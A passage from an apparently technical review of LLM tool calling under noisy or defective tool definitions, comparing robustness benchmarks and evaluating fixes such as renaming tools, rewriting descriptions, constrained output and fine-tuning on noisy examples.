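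WildToolBench has no clean version of each task, so its scores don't measure how much the users' habits lower accuracy. The closest available comparison is between the first task in a conversation and later ones, because the first cannot depend on earlier tasks. Average accuracy for the 16 models fell from 69% on the first task to 42% on the fourth. Missing details and long conversations are a likely cause, but the later tasks may also be harder in other ways.

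The scoring is strict too. People marked which calls depend on which others, and a program then listed every permitted sequence. A model fails the task as soon as it makes a call that fits none of these sequences, so a harmless extra lookup can count as a failure. This may help explain why GPT-5 completed fewer tasks correctly (49.1%) than the older GPT-4o (54.9%). Redundant calls were GPT-5's most common error, making up 32% of its errors. The researchers see such calls as bad planning, which is fair if calls are slow or expensive, but some users would still have received the right answer.

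None of this changes the main finding that models often mishandle unclear conversations. When a request lacked necessary details, even the best model asked for them only about half the time. But the tests used accurate tool definitions, so a developer can't predict the effect of bad definitions from these scores.

### When noise changes the ranking

Clean scores would still be enough for choosing a model if noise affected every model equally. It doesn't. On AgentRobustBench, LoopTool-32B leads MUA-RL-32B by 9.6 points on the clean cases and is slightly behind on the perturbed ones:

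| Accuracy (%) | LoopTool-32B | MUA-RL-32B | LoopTool's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cases | 77.9 | 68.3 | 9.6 |
| All perturbed cases | 50.8 | 52.7 | −1.9 |
| Runtime errors only | 38.3 | 46.5 | −8.2 |
| Estimate with the assumed frequencies | 74.4 | 66.2 | 8.2 |

If 80% of requests are clean, LoopTool keeps most of its lead over MUA-RL, though someone reading only the first two rows could think the models are equally good. MUA-RL would catch up only if noisy requests made up about 83% of the total, mixed in the benchmark's proportions. If runtime errors were the only noise, more than half of all first calls would have to fail for that to happen. LoopTool's lead on clean requests is barely larger than chance could produce if the two scores came from separate samples, so it would be worth testing both models on more clean cases before worrying about the noise.

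Noise is more likely to change how models rank on long tasks, because a larger share of those tasks contain it. In the AgentNoiseBench results for τ²-Bench, Qwen3-Max with thinking led GPT-5.2 by 6 points with clean tools and trailed it by 5 with noisy ones. The two models would score the same if 55% of tasks contained noise. For tasks with ten calls, a fault rate of about 8% per call would produce that share. This assumes that one ordinary fault does as much harm as the benchmark's noise, which its designers tuned to be harmful, so the real threshold is probably higher.

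The mix of requests can change how models rank even without noise in the tools. Gemini 2.0 Thinking leads ToolACE2-8B, a small model specialized for tool calling, by 6.5 points on WildToolBench. If 70% of tasks needed a single call and each of the other three types made up 10%, Gemini would score 58.4% and ToolACE2-8B 59.1%, which would make the cheaper model just as good a choice.

### Why Princeton found much smaller losses

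Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of the university's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), gives a far more favourable picture. It reports retention for 13 agents under runtime faults, changes to the structure of tools and results, and reworded requests. The averages and counts here are calculated from the page:

| Change | Average retention (%) | Lowest retention (%) | Agents with full retention |
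|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime faults | 97 | 81 | 7 of 13 |
| Structural changes | 95 | 72 | 9 of 13 |
| Reworded requests | 91 | 74 | 1 of 13 |

Eight of the agents lost most under reworded requests, three lost most under structural changes, and the other two had ties.

The paper behind the page is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and its account of the method explains most of the difference from AgentRobustBench. Rabanser and colleagues chose 20% of calls at random to receive a fault, usually a timeout or a server error. The software around the tool then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The model received an error only if all three attempts failed. The share of calls with an error that reached the model was therefore:

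$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

About 2% of calls returned an error, whereas every first call did in AgentRobustBench's runtime tests. According to the paper's text, the agent may retry, but the program printed in the paper retries the call before the agent learns of the fault.

The two results are compatible given how often errors occur. Multiplying o4-mini's drop of 27.6 points by the 2.1% error rate per call gives a loss of 0.6 points per call. Over a task with ten calls, about 19% of runs would include an error. Even an agent that failed all of those runs would keep 81% of its clean score. AgentRobustBench measures how well a model handles an error once it has received one, while Princeton's test measures how well a whole system works when its software hides most errors. A developer whose software retries failed calls should expect something closer to Princeton's result.

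The structural changes were also milder than the perturbations in other benchmarks. At the strength used, `reservation_id` became `reservationId`, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and the status "confirmed" became "CONFIRMED". Every name kept its meaning, and the software translated changed parameter names back before running the tool. High retention here doesn't show that the agents could handle a meaningless name or a false description. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that most models were near the maximum on both tests and that the tested changes are only some of those that agents meet in practice.

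Newer models may account for some of the difference. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while AgentRobustBench's only commercial model was o4-mini. No one has run both tests on the same models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Small samples limit what readers can conclude from the individual scores. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26 and ran each one five times. Accuracy was higher on these tasks, so faulty answer keys had made the models look worse than they were. Repeated runs don't add new tasks, and for the agent with the lowest retention under rewording, the entire loss amounts to about three tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also capped retention at 100%, which makes the average slightly too low because chance losses count in full while chance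 gains count as no change.

Repeated runs are still useful because an agent can get different results on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero where they could, and outcomes still varied. They measure consistency by averaging $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. One that completes every task in 60% of runs scores 0.04, although its accuracy is the same. The first agent's failures are easier to predict and avoid, while the second is more likely to succeed when it retries a failed task.

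The two benchmarks broadly agree on reworded requests. In AgentRobustBench, paraphrasing requests lowered scores by 2 points and adding typos lowered them by nearly 8. Princeton's page shows an average loss of about 5 points from combining the two. GPT-4o rewrote each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and minor typos. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but struggle with changes of wording. A simpler explanation is that every run of the rewording test used altered wording, whereas only about one call in fifty returned an error in the fault test.

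## Correcting tool definitions and checking calls

Developers can prevent many of these failures without retraining the model. They can change what the model reads, by renaming tools or rewriting descriptions, or they can make the software around the model stricter about the calls it accepts. Each repair deals with one kind of failure and can leave another behind:

| Failure | Repair | What can still go wrong |
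|---|---|---|
| The model writes a name that no tool has | Familiar names, constrained output or name matching | A valid call to the wrong tool |
| Two servers use the same tool name | A prefix for each server | Confusion between tools with similar functions |
| Several tools do the same job | Merge them or hide the extras | Harder parameters on the merged tool |
| The description is vague or false | Rewrite it and check it against the code | The code changes and the description doesn't |
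| A value has the wrong type or format | Typed parameters and fixed lists of values | A well-formed value that is false |
| A service fails briefly | A limited number of retries | A repeated action, such as a second booking |

### Renaming tools with PA-Tool

When GPT-3.5 called `predict_age` instead of the misspelled name in the list, it wrote the name one would expect such a tool to have. Lee and colleagues think that small models do this because they fall back on names they saw often in training. Their method, PA-Tool, therefore renames each tool and parameter to suit the model that will use it:

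1. The model reads a description and proposes a name for the tool or parameter. PA-Tool repeats this 32 times, with enough randomness for the proposals to vary.
2. PA-Tool scores each proposal $s_i$ by counting how many of the others have nearly the same spelling:

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{I}\big(d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\big)$$

3. The proposal with the highest score becomes the new name. In a tie, PA-Tool takes the one closest to the name that the model gives with randomness turned off.

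Here $d$ is the edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest proposal. If the longest proposal has 15 characters, two names count as similar when they are at most three edits apart. If two tools end up with the same name, the one with the higher score keeps it and the other takes its next-best proposal.

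The application stores a table of old and new tool names. For example, PA-Tool renamed a calorie-counting tool from `DietTool` to `diet_insights`. The model sees only the new names, and the application restores the old name in each call before running it, so the tools' code doesn't change.

On RoTBench's 105 clean cases, the new names raised tool selection accuracy by 6 to 11 points for four small models. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, from 58.1% to 68.6%, or 11 more cases with the right tool. But the number of cases where it also identified the right parameters rose only from 18 to 19, so nearly all of the extra cases still ended in a wrong call. Larger models had less room to improve. GPT-4.1-mini chose the right tool in four more cases and Llama 3.3 70B in one fewer, and both changes could be due to chance.

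Lee and colleagues also compared PA-Tool with simpler ways of choosing names on MetaTool, a much larger test of tool selection. These averages over the four small models and four kinds of task are calculated from their results:

| Source of the names | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original names | 66.1 |
| One proposal, with randomness off | 65.7 |
| Two people with software experience | 70.0 |
| Most frequent of 32 proposals | 72.1 |
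| PA-Tool | 72.6 |

The scoring formula improves the result by only half a point over taking the most frequent proposal. Having people choose clearer names produced more than half of PA-Tool's gain, so a developer with a short tool list could start by choosing clearer names by hand.

### Noisy names and wrong descriptions

Lee and colleagues reran RoTBench's noisy environments to find out how much small models depend on names. Llama 3.1 8B's tool selection fell from 58.1% in Clean to 37.1% in Slight and 31.9% in Medium. It was 48.6% in Heavy, where half of the cases have shuffled tool names. Misspelled and meaningless names hurt selection more than shuffled ones, whereas the pattern for GPT-4 in 2024 was the reverse. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because shuffled names still look like real tool names. The right tool probably has a corrupted name in only about a quarter of the Slight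 and Medium cases. That is too few to explain the whole drop, so corrupted names elsewhere in the definitions probably hurt selection too.

PA-Tool has a single score for all five environments, 68.6% for this model. The score comes from the clean environment and is applied to the noisy ones without separate measurements. The reason is that PA-Tool proposes tool names from descriptions alone, and RoTBench leaves those descriptions unchanged, so corrupting a tool's name can't affect its new name. This argument is sound for tool names but slightly weaker for parameters. The prompt for naming a parameter includes the tool's name, which could introduce noise if it is the original name rather than the new one, and some Heavy cases add a parameter that PA-Tool would also have to name.

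PA-Tool generates tool names from descriptions, so it depends on those descriptions being accurate. For example, tau-bench's `search_onestop_flight` has a description that wrongly says it searches for direct flights. PA-Tool would probably rename it to something like `search_direct_flight`, removing the model's only correct clue to what the tool does. The descriptions therefore need to be checked before PA-Tool generates names from them.

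### How many descriptions are defective

Two 2026 studies looked for defects in MCP tool descriptions. Both call these defects "smells", a programmer's term for signs of poor quality. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, had language models score the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. They found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions and an unclear statement of purpose in 56%. Other common defects were missing limitations, missing advice on when to use the tool, and poorly explained parameters. The 97.1% figure partly reflects a demanding standard, since a tool with an obvious use may work well without a list of its limitations. The unclear statements of purpose are more worrying, because a model needs to know what a tool is for to choose it.

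Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared descriptions with the code behind them, which can reveal false statements as well as missing ones. They used GPT-4o-mini to find the problems in a collection of 10,831 servers from March 2025. The most common were:

| Problem | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Tool name also used elsewhere | 7,894 |
| Confusing description of the function | 3,572 |
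| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 |
| No description of the returned values | 3,093 |
| No statement of when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Irrelevant detail | 2,904 |

Repeated names top the list, but false parameter descriptions may matter more because they can cause failures even when an application uses only one server, as they did for Loki and NetBox. If GPT-4o-mini judged these cases correctly, such descriptions are common.

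To find out which defects matter, Wang, Li and colleagues wrote good and bad versions of descriptions for ten kinds of server and replaced the tool names with random identifiers. Clearly stating what a tool does and when to use it raised the rate at which GPT-4o-mini chose it from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised the rate by 8.8 percentage points, completeness by 5.9 and conciseness by 1.5. A clear statement of the function mattered most for short requests such as "Read file", which gave the model little other information.

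They also rewrote one server's description in each of ten groups of five equivalent servers, and the model chose that server 72% of the time. They compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, but the servers' actual shares before the rewriting could have been quite different. Because the servers in each group were equivalent, the result is mainly about which one the model picks, much like the earlier finding that claims in a description shift a model's choice. A user benefits only if the better-described server also leads to more correct calls.

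### Whether rewriting raises task success

Hasan and colleagues tested this more directly by having a language model fill in everything missing from the tool descriptions, then running agents on a benchmark called MCP-Universe. The median gain in task success was 5.85 percentage points, but results got worse in one case in six, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67%. Extra steps take more time and money and expose the agent to more faults. If each call has an independent 3% chance of failing, going from 10 calls to 17 raises the chance of at least one failure from 26% to 40%.

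Shorter versions that kept only some of the components often did as well as the full ones, so the improvement did not come from the added length. Removing the examples caused no statistically significant loss for any combination of model and subject area. OpenAI's guide to function calling, as Microsoft quotes it, recommends examples for correcting recurring failures but warns that they may hurt reasoning models' performance. A sensible compromise is to add an example only when it fixes an observed error.

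A larger gain comes from Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*. They trained a model to rewrite descriptions, using improved versions based partly on logs of successful and failed calls. The trained model, Trace-Free+, then rewrote the descriptions of tools it had never seen, without any logs. GPT-4.1 completed this share of the requests that needed several steps:

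| Descriptions | Requests completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 33.5 |
| Rewritten by a model following general guidelines | 41.5 |
| Rewritten by Trace-Free+ | 44.6 |

The simple rewrite produced 8 of the 11 points gained, and on single-step requests it did slightly better than Trace-Free+. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) similarly reports that one rewrite by a language model achieved most of the available improvement in a deployed product. So a developer should probably try one ordinary rewrite before building anything more elaborate. Guo and colleagues' figures may be higher than a real agent would achieve, because their test program made the correct call at each step even if the model had chosen wrongly. The gains were also much smaller on the Berkeley leaderboard's cases, at most 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

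Rewriting a tool's description can fix a wrong argument as well as a wrong choice of tool. One tool in Guo and colleagues' paper looks up the year a scientific work was published. When asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation, the agent searched for "Law of Universal Gravitation", which isn't the title of a work. When the rewritten description specified the full title, the agent sent *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

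A rewriter can also introduce errors. In another of Guo and colleagues' examples, a tool that rates an address's walkability had a parameter description copied from a film database. Trace-Free+ replaced the description and added rules, such as allowing only "1" for the option to include cycling. It inferred these rules from the tool's definition without calling the tool. They may well be right, but a false rule would be worse than a vague description, so someone should test each new rule on the tool.

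Shortening tool descriptions can also reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues had small models shorten the MetaTool descriptions to one or two sentences. Accuracy improved on many tasks, but Llama 3.2 3B's score for telling similar tools apart fell from 55.0% to 45.3%, perhaps because the short versions left out the differences between the tools.

Long descriptions do cause trouble, though. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports developers' complaints about tools that failed because their descriptions were too long, and about prompts that reached about 11,700 tokens, 40% of them MCP instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* mentions cases where tool definitions and results took up more than 50,000 tokens before the agent read the request.

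Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) suggests describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, explaining special formats and terms that an experienced user takes for granted. It also recommends unambiguous parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude needlessly added "2025" to queries, which skewed the results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description. The post also reports that Claude improved Anthropic's internal tools beyond versions written by its researchers, as measured on tasks not used in the rewriting. Anthropic was testing its own model on its own tools, but using separate test tasks is good practice for anyone, because a description can easily become tailored to the examples used to write it.

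### Constraining the model's output

A model writes a call one token at a time. With constrained output, the software running the model blocks any token that can't lead to a permitted call, so the call can only name a tool on the list. The same method can enforce parameter names, data types and fixed lists of values if the definition includes them.

Lee and colleagues constrained the tool name and the format of the call, but not the arguments. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's tool selection score on RoTBench from 12.4% to 65.7%, which suggests that most of its failures were formatting errors. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 6.7 points. On MetaTool questions where no listed tool was suitable, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, even though "None" was a permitted answer. Both Llama models improved on the same questions, so it is worth testing this on each model.

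The `predict_age` case shows the limits of the method. The right tool is registered as `predOict_aTge`. Suppose the list also has a tool called `predict_gender` (added here for illustration), and a user asks for the likely age of someone called Maria. Without a constraint, the model writes `predict_age` and the call fails. With one, the model can still begin with `predict_`, but it can then only complete `predict_gender`, so it makes a valid call to the wrong tool instead of failing obviously. If no other name began with `pred`, a model that started that way would have to finish with the right name. It could still send "Mario" instead of "Maria", because both are valid text.

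Matching the name after the model has finished writing works better in this example, because `predict_age` is two edits away from the right name and five from the wrong one. Lee and colleagues found little benefit from matching invalid names to the nearest valid one, but they used RoTBench's clean names and matched by shared words or meaning rather than spelling. Their result is therefore weak evidence about misspelled names. For tools that send money or delete files, the application should return the valid names to the model and let it try again, because a wrong guess could do serious damage.

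Type checks have similar limits. The Loki server's time parameter took text, so "1h ago" would pass a check for text. A format check would reject it, but writing one requires knowing which formats the code accepts. A developer who knew that could correct the description instead.

### Name spaces, duplicate tools and retries

A namespace keeps one server's tool names separate from another's. MCP has no formal system for this, so some applications add a prefix themselves, and Microsoft notes that Claude Code does so. The two clashing `create_issue` tools would become `github_create_issue` and `jira_create_issue`, and the application would remove the prefix before passing the call to the server. Anthropic found that accuracy depended on whether the server's name came at the start or the end of the tool name, and that the better position varied by model. Microsoft would like MCP to support nested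 namespaces, so that an agent could choose a category first and read only the tools in it.

Prefixes don't help a model decide between two tools that do nearly the same thing. If the tools are true duplicates, the application can hide one. Developers who control the code can also merge tools that agents usually call together. Anthropic suggests replacing separate tools for a customer's details, transactions and notes with a single `get_customer_context`. The model then has fewer choices and fewer results to carry from one call to the next. Merging goes too far if the new tool needs a dozen optional parameters, because the model may then choose the right tool but fail to identify the right parameters. According to Microsoft, the tool-hosting company Composio reported that simplifying nested parameters improved tool calling by 47%.

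Retry rules should depend on both the error and the tool. An application can safely repeat a weather lookup after a timeout if it waits longer before each attempt and limits the number of attempts. It should not automatically retry after a refused login or a timed-out booking. MCP definitions can include notes that mark destructive tools. These notes help the application decide which calls are safe to repeat, but the tool's author writes them and may get them wrong.

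Retry rules also can't rely on MCP's error flag, which servers often leave unset. Tool authors can make recovery easier by including the correction in the error message. If a model supplies `city` to the weather tool, "Unknown parameter `city`; use `location`, for example New York" is far more useful than an error code. The gains from hints on ToolBench-X suggest that such messages are worth writing.

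### Repairing one definition

Hasan and colleagues describe a Yahoo Finance server with a tool called `get_historical_stock_prices`. Its definition listed a ticker symbol, an interval and a `period` such as `1mo` or `5y`. The description of `period` also gave "use start and end" as an alternative, but the definition had no such parameters and no date format. When users asked about a particular month, the agent requested several years of prices. It chose the right tool but failed at parameter identification, because the definition had no clear way to request one month.

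The first step in repairing this is to check what the code accepts. If the server can't filter by date, rewriting the description won't help, and the developer has to change the code or remove the mention of start and end. Another version of the server does have date parameters, `start_date` and `end_date`, in the format yyyy-mm-dd. Its description doesn't say whether the results include the end date. A developer can find out by requesting prices from Monday 3 March to Friday 7 March 2025 and looking for Friday's price. Suppose it is missing. The repaired definition could then read as follows, with the shorter intervals left out to save space:

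```json
{
  "name": "get_historical_stock_prices",
  "description": "Past share prices for one company between two dates",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticker": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Ticker symbol, e.g. AAPL"
      },
      "start_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "format": "date",
        "description": "First day to include, yyyy-mm-dd"
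      },
      "end_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "format": "date",
        "description": "Day after the last day to include, yyyy-mm-dd"
      },
      "interval": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["1d", "5d", "1wk", "1mo", "3mo"],
        "description": "Time between prices; 1d if omitted"
      }
    },
    "required": ["ticker", "start_date", "end_date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
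  }
}
```

For Apple's prices in March 2026, the model should now send `2026-03-01` and `2026-04-01`. An application that enforces the definition will reject a parameter called `start` or a date written as "March 2026", but it will accept `2025-03-01`, which is a valid date in the wrong year.

The repair also removes `period`, so a request for the past month of prices, which used to work, now depends on the model having today's date. The application can supply the date with each request, or the developer can keep `period` as an alternative and explain when to use it. Before releasing either version, the developer should test the old and new definitions on the same requests, including some that the old definition handled well.

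## Fine-tuning on examples with noisy tool definitions

Developers can't always correct a bad tool definition, because many of their tools come from servers that other people run. They can instead train the model to cope with noise, most directly by supervised fine-tuning on examples where the tool list is noisy but the target call is correct. Ye and colleagues tried this in the paper that introduced RoTBench, naming the method RoTTuning and the resulting model RoTLLaMA.

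### How RoTTuning works

1. **Write requests.** GPT-4 received the documentation for some tools, three of RoTBench's 105 test queries and two queries it had generated earlier, and wrote seven new ones. The researchers discarded any that shared too much wording with the examples, which left 4,077.
2. **Record correct calls.** GPT-4 worked through each query with the tools, in up to nine turns. Each turn became one training example, for a total of 12,247.
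3. **Add noise.** The researchers copied some of these examples and changed the names by the rules of RoTBench's noisy environments. They made 3,000 copies each for Slight, Medium and Heavy, and 1,500 for Union. The 10,500 noisy copies brought the total to 22,747 examples.
4. **Fine-tune.** They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on the whole set five times over, using a technique called LoRA.

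In a clean example, the tool list might include `get_weather`, and the target call would use that name. A noisy copy might rename the tool to `rehtaew_teg` in both the list and the target call but leave its description unchanged. A call to `get_weather` would then no longer match the target, so the model has to find the tool by its description and copy the name exactly.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

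$$W' = W + BA$$

For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the two together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Ye and colleagues chose LoRA because earlier research had found it generalized better than full fine-tuning. When they used full fine-tuning on the same data, the average score fell slightly and the variation between environments hardly changed, so LoRA doesn't explain RoTLLaMA's stability.

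### What the noisy copies added

To isolate the effect of the noise, Ye and colleagues trained a second model with LoRA on the clean examples alone:

| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool selection (%)** | | | | | |
| RoTLLaMA | 76.19 | 72.38 | 70.48 | 65.24 | 63.81 |
| Without noisy copies | 74.29 | 65.24 | 61.90 | 50.48 | 40.00 |
| GPT-4 | 80.00 | 77.14 | 84.29 | 60.00 | 58.10 |
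| **Full call (%)** | | | | | |
| RoTLLaMA | 42.86 | 36.19 | 34.29 | 28.10 | 28.57 |
| Without noisy copies | 45.71 | 31.90 | 30.48 | 10.48 | 12.38 |
| GPT-4 | 40.00 | 35.71 | 46.19 | 25.24 | 30.48 |

The noisy copies helped most in Heavy and Union. In Heavy, they raised the number of correct calls from 22 to 59 out of 210, and in Union from 13 to 30 out of 105. Both gains are too large to be due to chance, but the gains of about 4 points on full calls in Slight and Medium could be.

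RoTLLaMA also almost stopped inventing tool names, as one would expect after extensive training on copying odd ones. It called a nonexistent tool 3 times in 840 cases, compared with 23 times for GPT-4.

Noisy training could make a model worse on clean cases, but RoTLLaMA made only three fewer correct calls in Clean than the model trained without noisy copies, a difference too small to mean much. Outside tool calling, *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports similar results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Several models did best when at least half of their training instructions were noisy, and some improved slightly on clean instructions. One exception was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which did best on one mildly noisy test after training on clean instructions.

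Ye and colleagues' main result is that RoTTuning raises scores by an average of 16.10 points across the environments. That figure overstates the effect of the noisy copies, because the comparison model had neither the copies nor LoRA. Removing only the noisy copies lowers the five-environment average by 11.2 points on tool selection and 7.8 points on full calls. Some of this drop may come from less training, since the copies nearly doubled the number of examples. Replacing the copies with an equal number of extra clean examples would have made a fairer comparison. But extra training alone should also have raised the clean scores, which barely changed.

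The researchers also conclude that RoTLLaMA is far more stable than GPT-4, based on the gap between each model's best and worst environments. For GPT-4's tool selection they give a gap of 21.90 points, which is the fall from Clean to Union. GPT-4's best score was in Medium, so the correct figure is 26.19:

| Points lost | RoTLLaMA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection, best to worst | 12.38 | 26.19 |
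| Tool selection, Clean to Union | 12.38 | 21.90 |
| Full call, best to worst | 14.76 | 20.95 |
| Full call, Clean to Union | 14.29 | 9.52 |

The correction strengthens the paper's case on tool selection. But GPT-4 lost fewer correct full calls between Clean and Union, dropping from 42 to 32 while RoTLLaMA dropped from 45 to 30. Chance could easily account for that difference. RoTLLaMA's later losses came largely from argument filling. When it had the right tool and parameters, it supplied the right values 78% of the time in Clean and 64% in Union.

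The same training data had a mixed effect on ToolLLaMA-2-7B, which was already trained to use tools. The retrained model's tool-selection score dropped by 13.3 points from Clean to Union, compared with 26.7 points for the second version of ToolLLaMA-2-7B. Its full-call score was 12.4 points higher than that version's in both environments, so it made more correct calls under noise, but the drop in that score was still 9.5 points.

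### Testing on the noise used in training

These tests favoured RoTLLaMA in several ways. The training queries grew out of the 105 test queries. The check for shared wording apparently compared each new query only with the examples in its own prompt, so a near-copy of a different test query could have stayed in. The training and test tools also seem to come from the same collection. A model that has met a tool's description many times, under its real name and several corrupted ones, may simply recognize the tool. (By contrast, Zhou and colleagues kept AgentRobustBench's 199 requests separate from the data they used for training.)

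RoTLLaMA was also trained on the kind of noise it was tested on, including many examples of the meaningless mandatory parameters that Heavy adds. Few real tools have parameters like these. RoTLLaMA identified the right parameters in 39.05% of Heavy cases, compared with 14.29% for the model trained without noisy copies, but part of that gain may come from having learned the benchmark's rules.

None of this matters to a developer who knows exactly what noise to expect and trains for it. Most developers don't know, so they need evidence that practice with one kind of noise helps with others. Ye and colleagues provide some in an appendix, where they trained four more models with noise from a single environment each. These are the full-call scores:

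| Noise in training | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.71 | 31.90 | 30.48 | 10.48 | 12.38 |
| Slight | 43.81 | 40.00 | 38.10 | 12.86 | 19.05 |
| Medium | 48.57 | 31.90 | 36.67 | 10.48 | 17.14 |
| Heavy | 44.76 | 35.24 | 36.67 | 24.76 | 21.90 |
| Union | 42.86 | 30.95 | 38.57 | 19.05 | 27.62 |

Generalization in this table is patchy, although the paper describes it as strong. Training on reversed and random names gave no benefit in Slight or Heavy. Training on misspellings added 2 points in Heavy, compared with 14 from training on Heavy's own noise. Heavy training did raise the score in every noisy environment, though some gains are small enough to be chance.

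A likely reason is that the environments train different behavior. To handle a garbled name like `rehtaew_teg`, a model only has to learn that names can look strange. With shuffled names, a normal-looking name can be wrong, so the model has to learn to check every tool's description. If this explanation is right, false names are more useful in training than garbled ones, even for a developer who expects mostly typos.

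### TL-Training: similar scores without noisy examples

Later work by largely the same team raises doubts about whether noisy examples are necessary. In *TL-Training*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 12,247 examples behind RoTLLaMA and found that about 17% contained errors in GPT-4's tool calls. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model the errors, and noisy copies of the examples repeat them.

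The new method used only 1,217 examples, with calls written by GPT-4o, and changed the training in three ways. First, failed calls and their error messages stayed in the examples, but the model was not trained to write those calls. The researchers identified failed calls by the tools' error messages, so the model would still have been trained to write any wrong calls that returned a normal result.

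The second change gives more weight to the tokens that decide which tool the model calls. Between a third and a half of the wrong tools chosen by two older models had names that began like the right one. If a list contains `get_weather` and `get_forecast`, the token after `get_` settles the choice. These key tokens, which always include the first token of the name, receive a weight of

$$w = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{\text{number of other tokens}}{\text{number of key tokens}},\ 1\right),\ 9\right)$$

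With two key tokens and eight others, a mistake on a key token counts four times as much as usual.

The third change adds a round of reinforcement learning, so TL-Training is not purely supervised. The reward is 1 for a correct call, −0.25 for a wrong argument value, −1.5 for the wrong tool, and −2 for a nonexistent tool or an unreadable call.

The researchers applied all this to CodeLLaMA-2-7B, a version of LLaMA-2 for writing code. They report that the resulting model, trained without noisy examples, matched or beat RoTLLaMA at every stage in all five RoTBench environments, although their scores show that it got one fewer case right in parameter identification in the Clean environment. In that environment, it chose the right tool in 83.81% of cases, compared with RoTLLaMA's 76.19%, and the two had the same full-call score.

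Noisy examples are evidently not the only way to reach RoTLLaMA's level, but it is much less clear why this model reached it without them. CodeLLaMA may be better at copying names exactly, since code fails if a name is one letter off. NexusRaven-13B-v2, which copied names most accurately in the original tests, also started from a CodeLLaMA model. This model also had the advantage of familiar tools, because the 1,217 examples used tools from ToolEyes, the source of RoTBench's queries.

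The separate changes were tested only in the clean environment. There, CodeLLaMA with ordinary fine-tuning on the 1,217 examples scored 76.19% in tool selection and 55.24% in parameter identification, the same as RoTLLaMA. Testing this ordinary model in the noisy environments would show how much of the robustness came from the base model and the data. Adding noisy copies of the examples to TL-Training would show whether the two approaches work better together.

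Anyone planning to train on noisy copies should first check the calls in the original examples. At RoTTuning's error rate, about 2,100 of those examples would need to be corrected or removed.

### Hiding names during training

If only some names are corrupted, a model can still rely on the rest. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced every tool and parameter name in some training examples with a random string and changed the target call to match, a method they call function masking. They also changed the default values and moved them into the parameter descriptions. Instead of `get_weather` and `location`, the model might see `Xq7f` and `pk2`, so it has to use the descriptions to work out which tool to call and what to supply.

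The method targets habits from training that no longer fit. For example, a model that has learned that `timeout` takes a whole number of seconds may send 10 to a tool whose `timeout` takes text such as "10s". This is an argument-filling error caused by a sensible but familiar name, and RoTBench has no noise of that kind.

Lin and colleagues masked the names in the Seal-Tools benchmark and compared their Hammer model with xLAM-1B-fc, an existing tool-calling model. xLAM's scores dropped sharply, and Hammer's dropped much less. This test, too, makes the same change as the training, so it shows that Hammer learned to do without names but gives little evidence about how it handles other noise.

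In a more informative experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, on Seal-Tools with different shares of masked examples. More masking slowed the model's progress on Seal-Tools but improved its results on API-Bank, which has different tools with ordinary names. Masking therefore seems to help a model use unfamiliar tools. The slower progress may be temporary, since each model went through the data only once.

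The method also worked well at larger scale. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two DeepSeek-Coder models, from the same family as xLAM's base models, on largely the same data as xLAM. Across five tests, the 7-billion-parameter version had an average full-call score of 74.9, compared with 67.7 for xLAM. For the smaller version, the scores were 70.9 and 66.8. Masking may not account for all of the improvement, because the new data also included 7,500 examples where no listed tool was suitable and the right answer was to make no call. Lin and colleagues added these examples because training a model to choose tools had made it worse at declining to use one.

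A model that relies on descriptions is more vulnerable to wrong ones, such as the description of tau-bench's `search_onestop_flight`. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports that replacing a tool's description hurt Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High more than any other edit to its tools, although it was the smallest change. Adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered the model's score by only about 5 points. Masking is therefore safest where someone has checked the descriptions against the code.

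### Noise that training did not include

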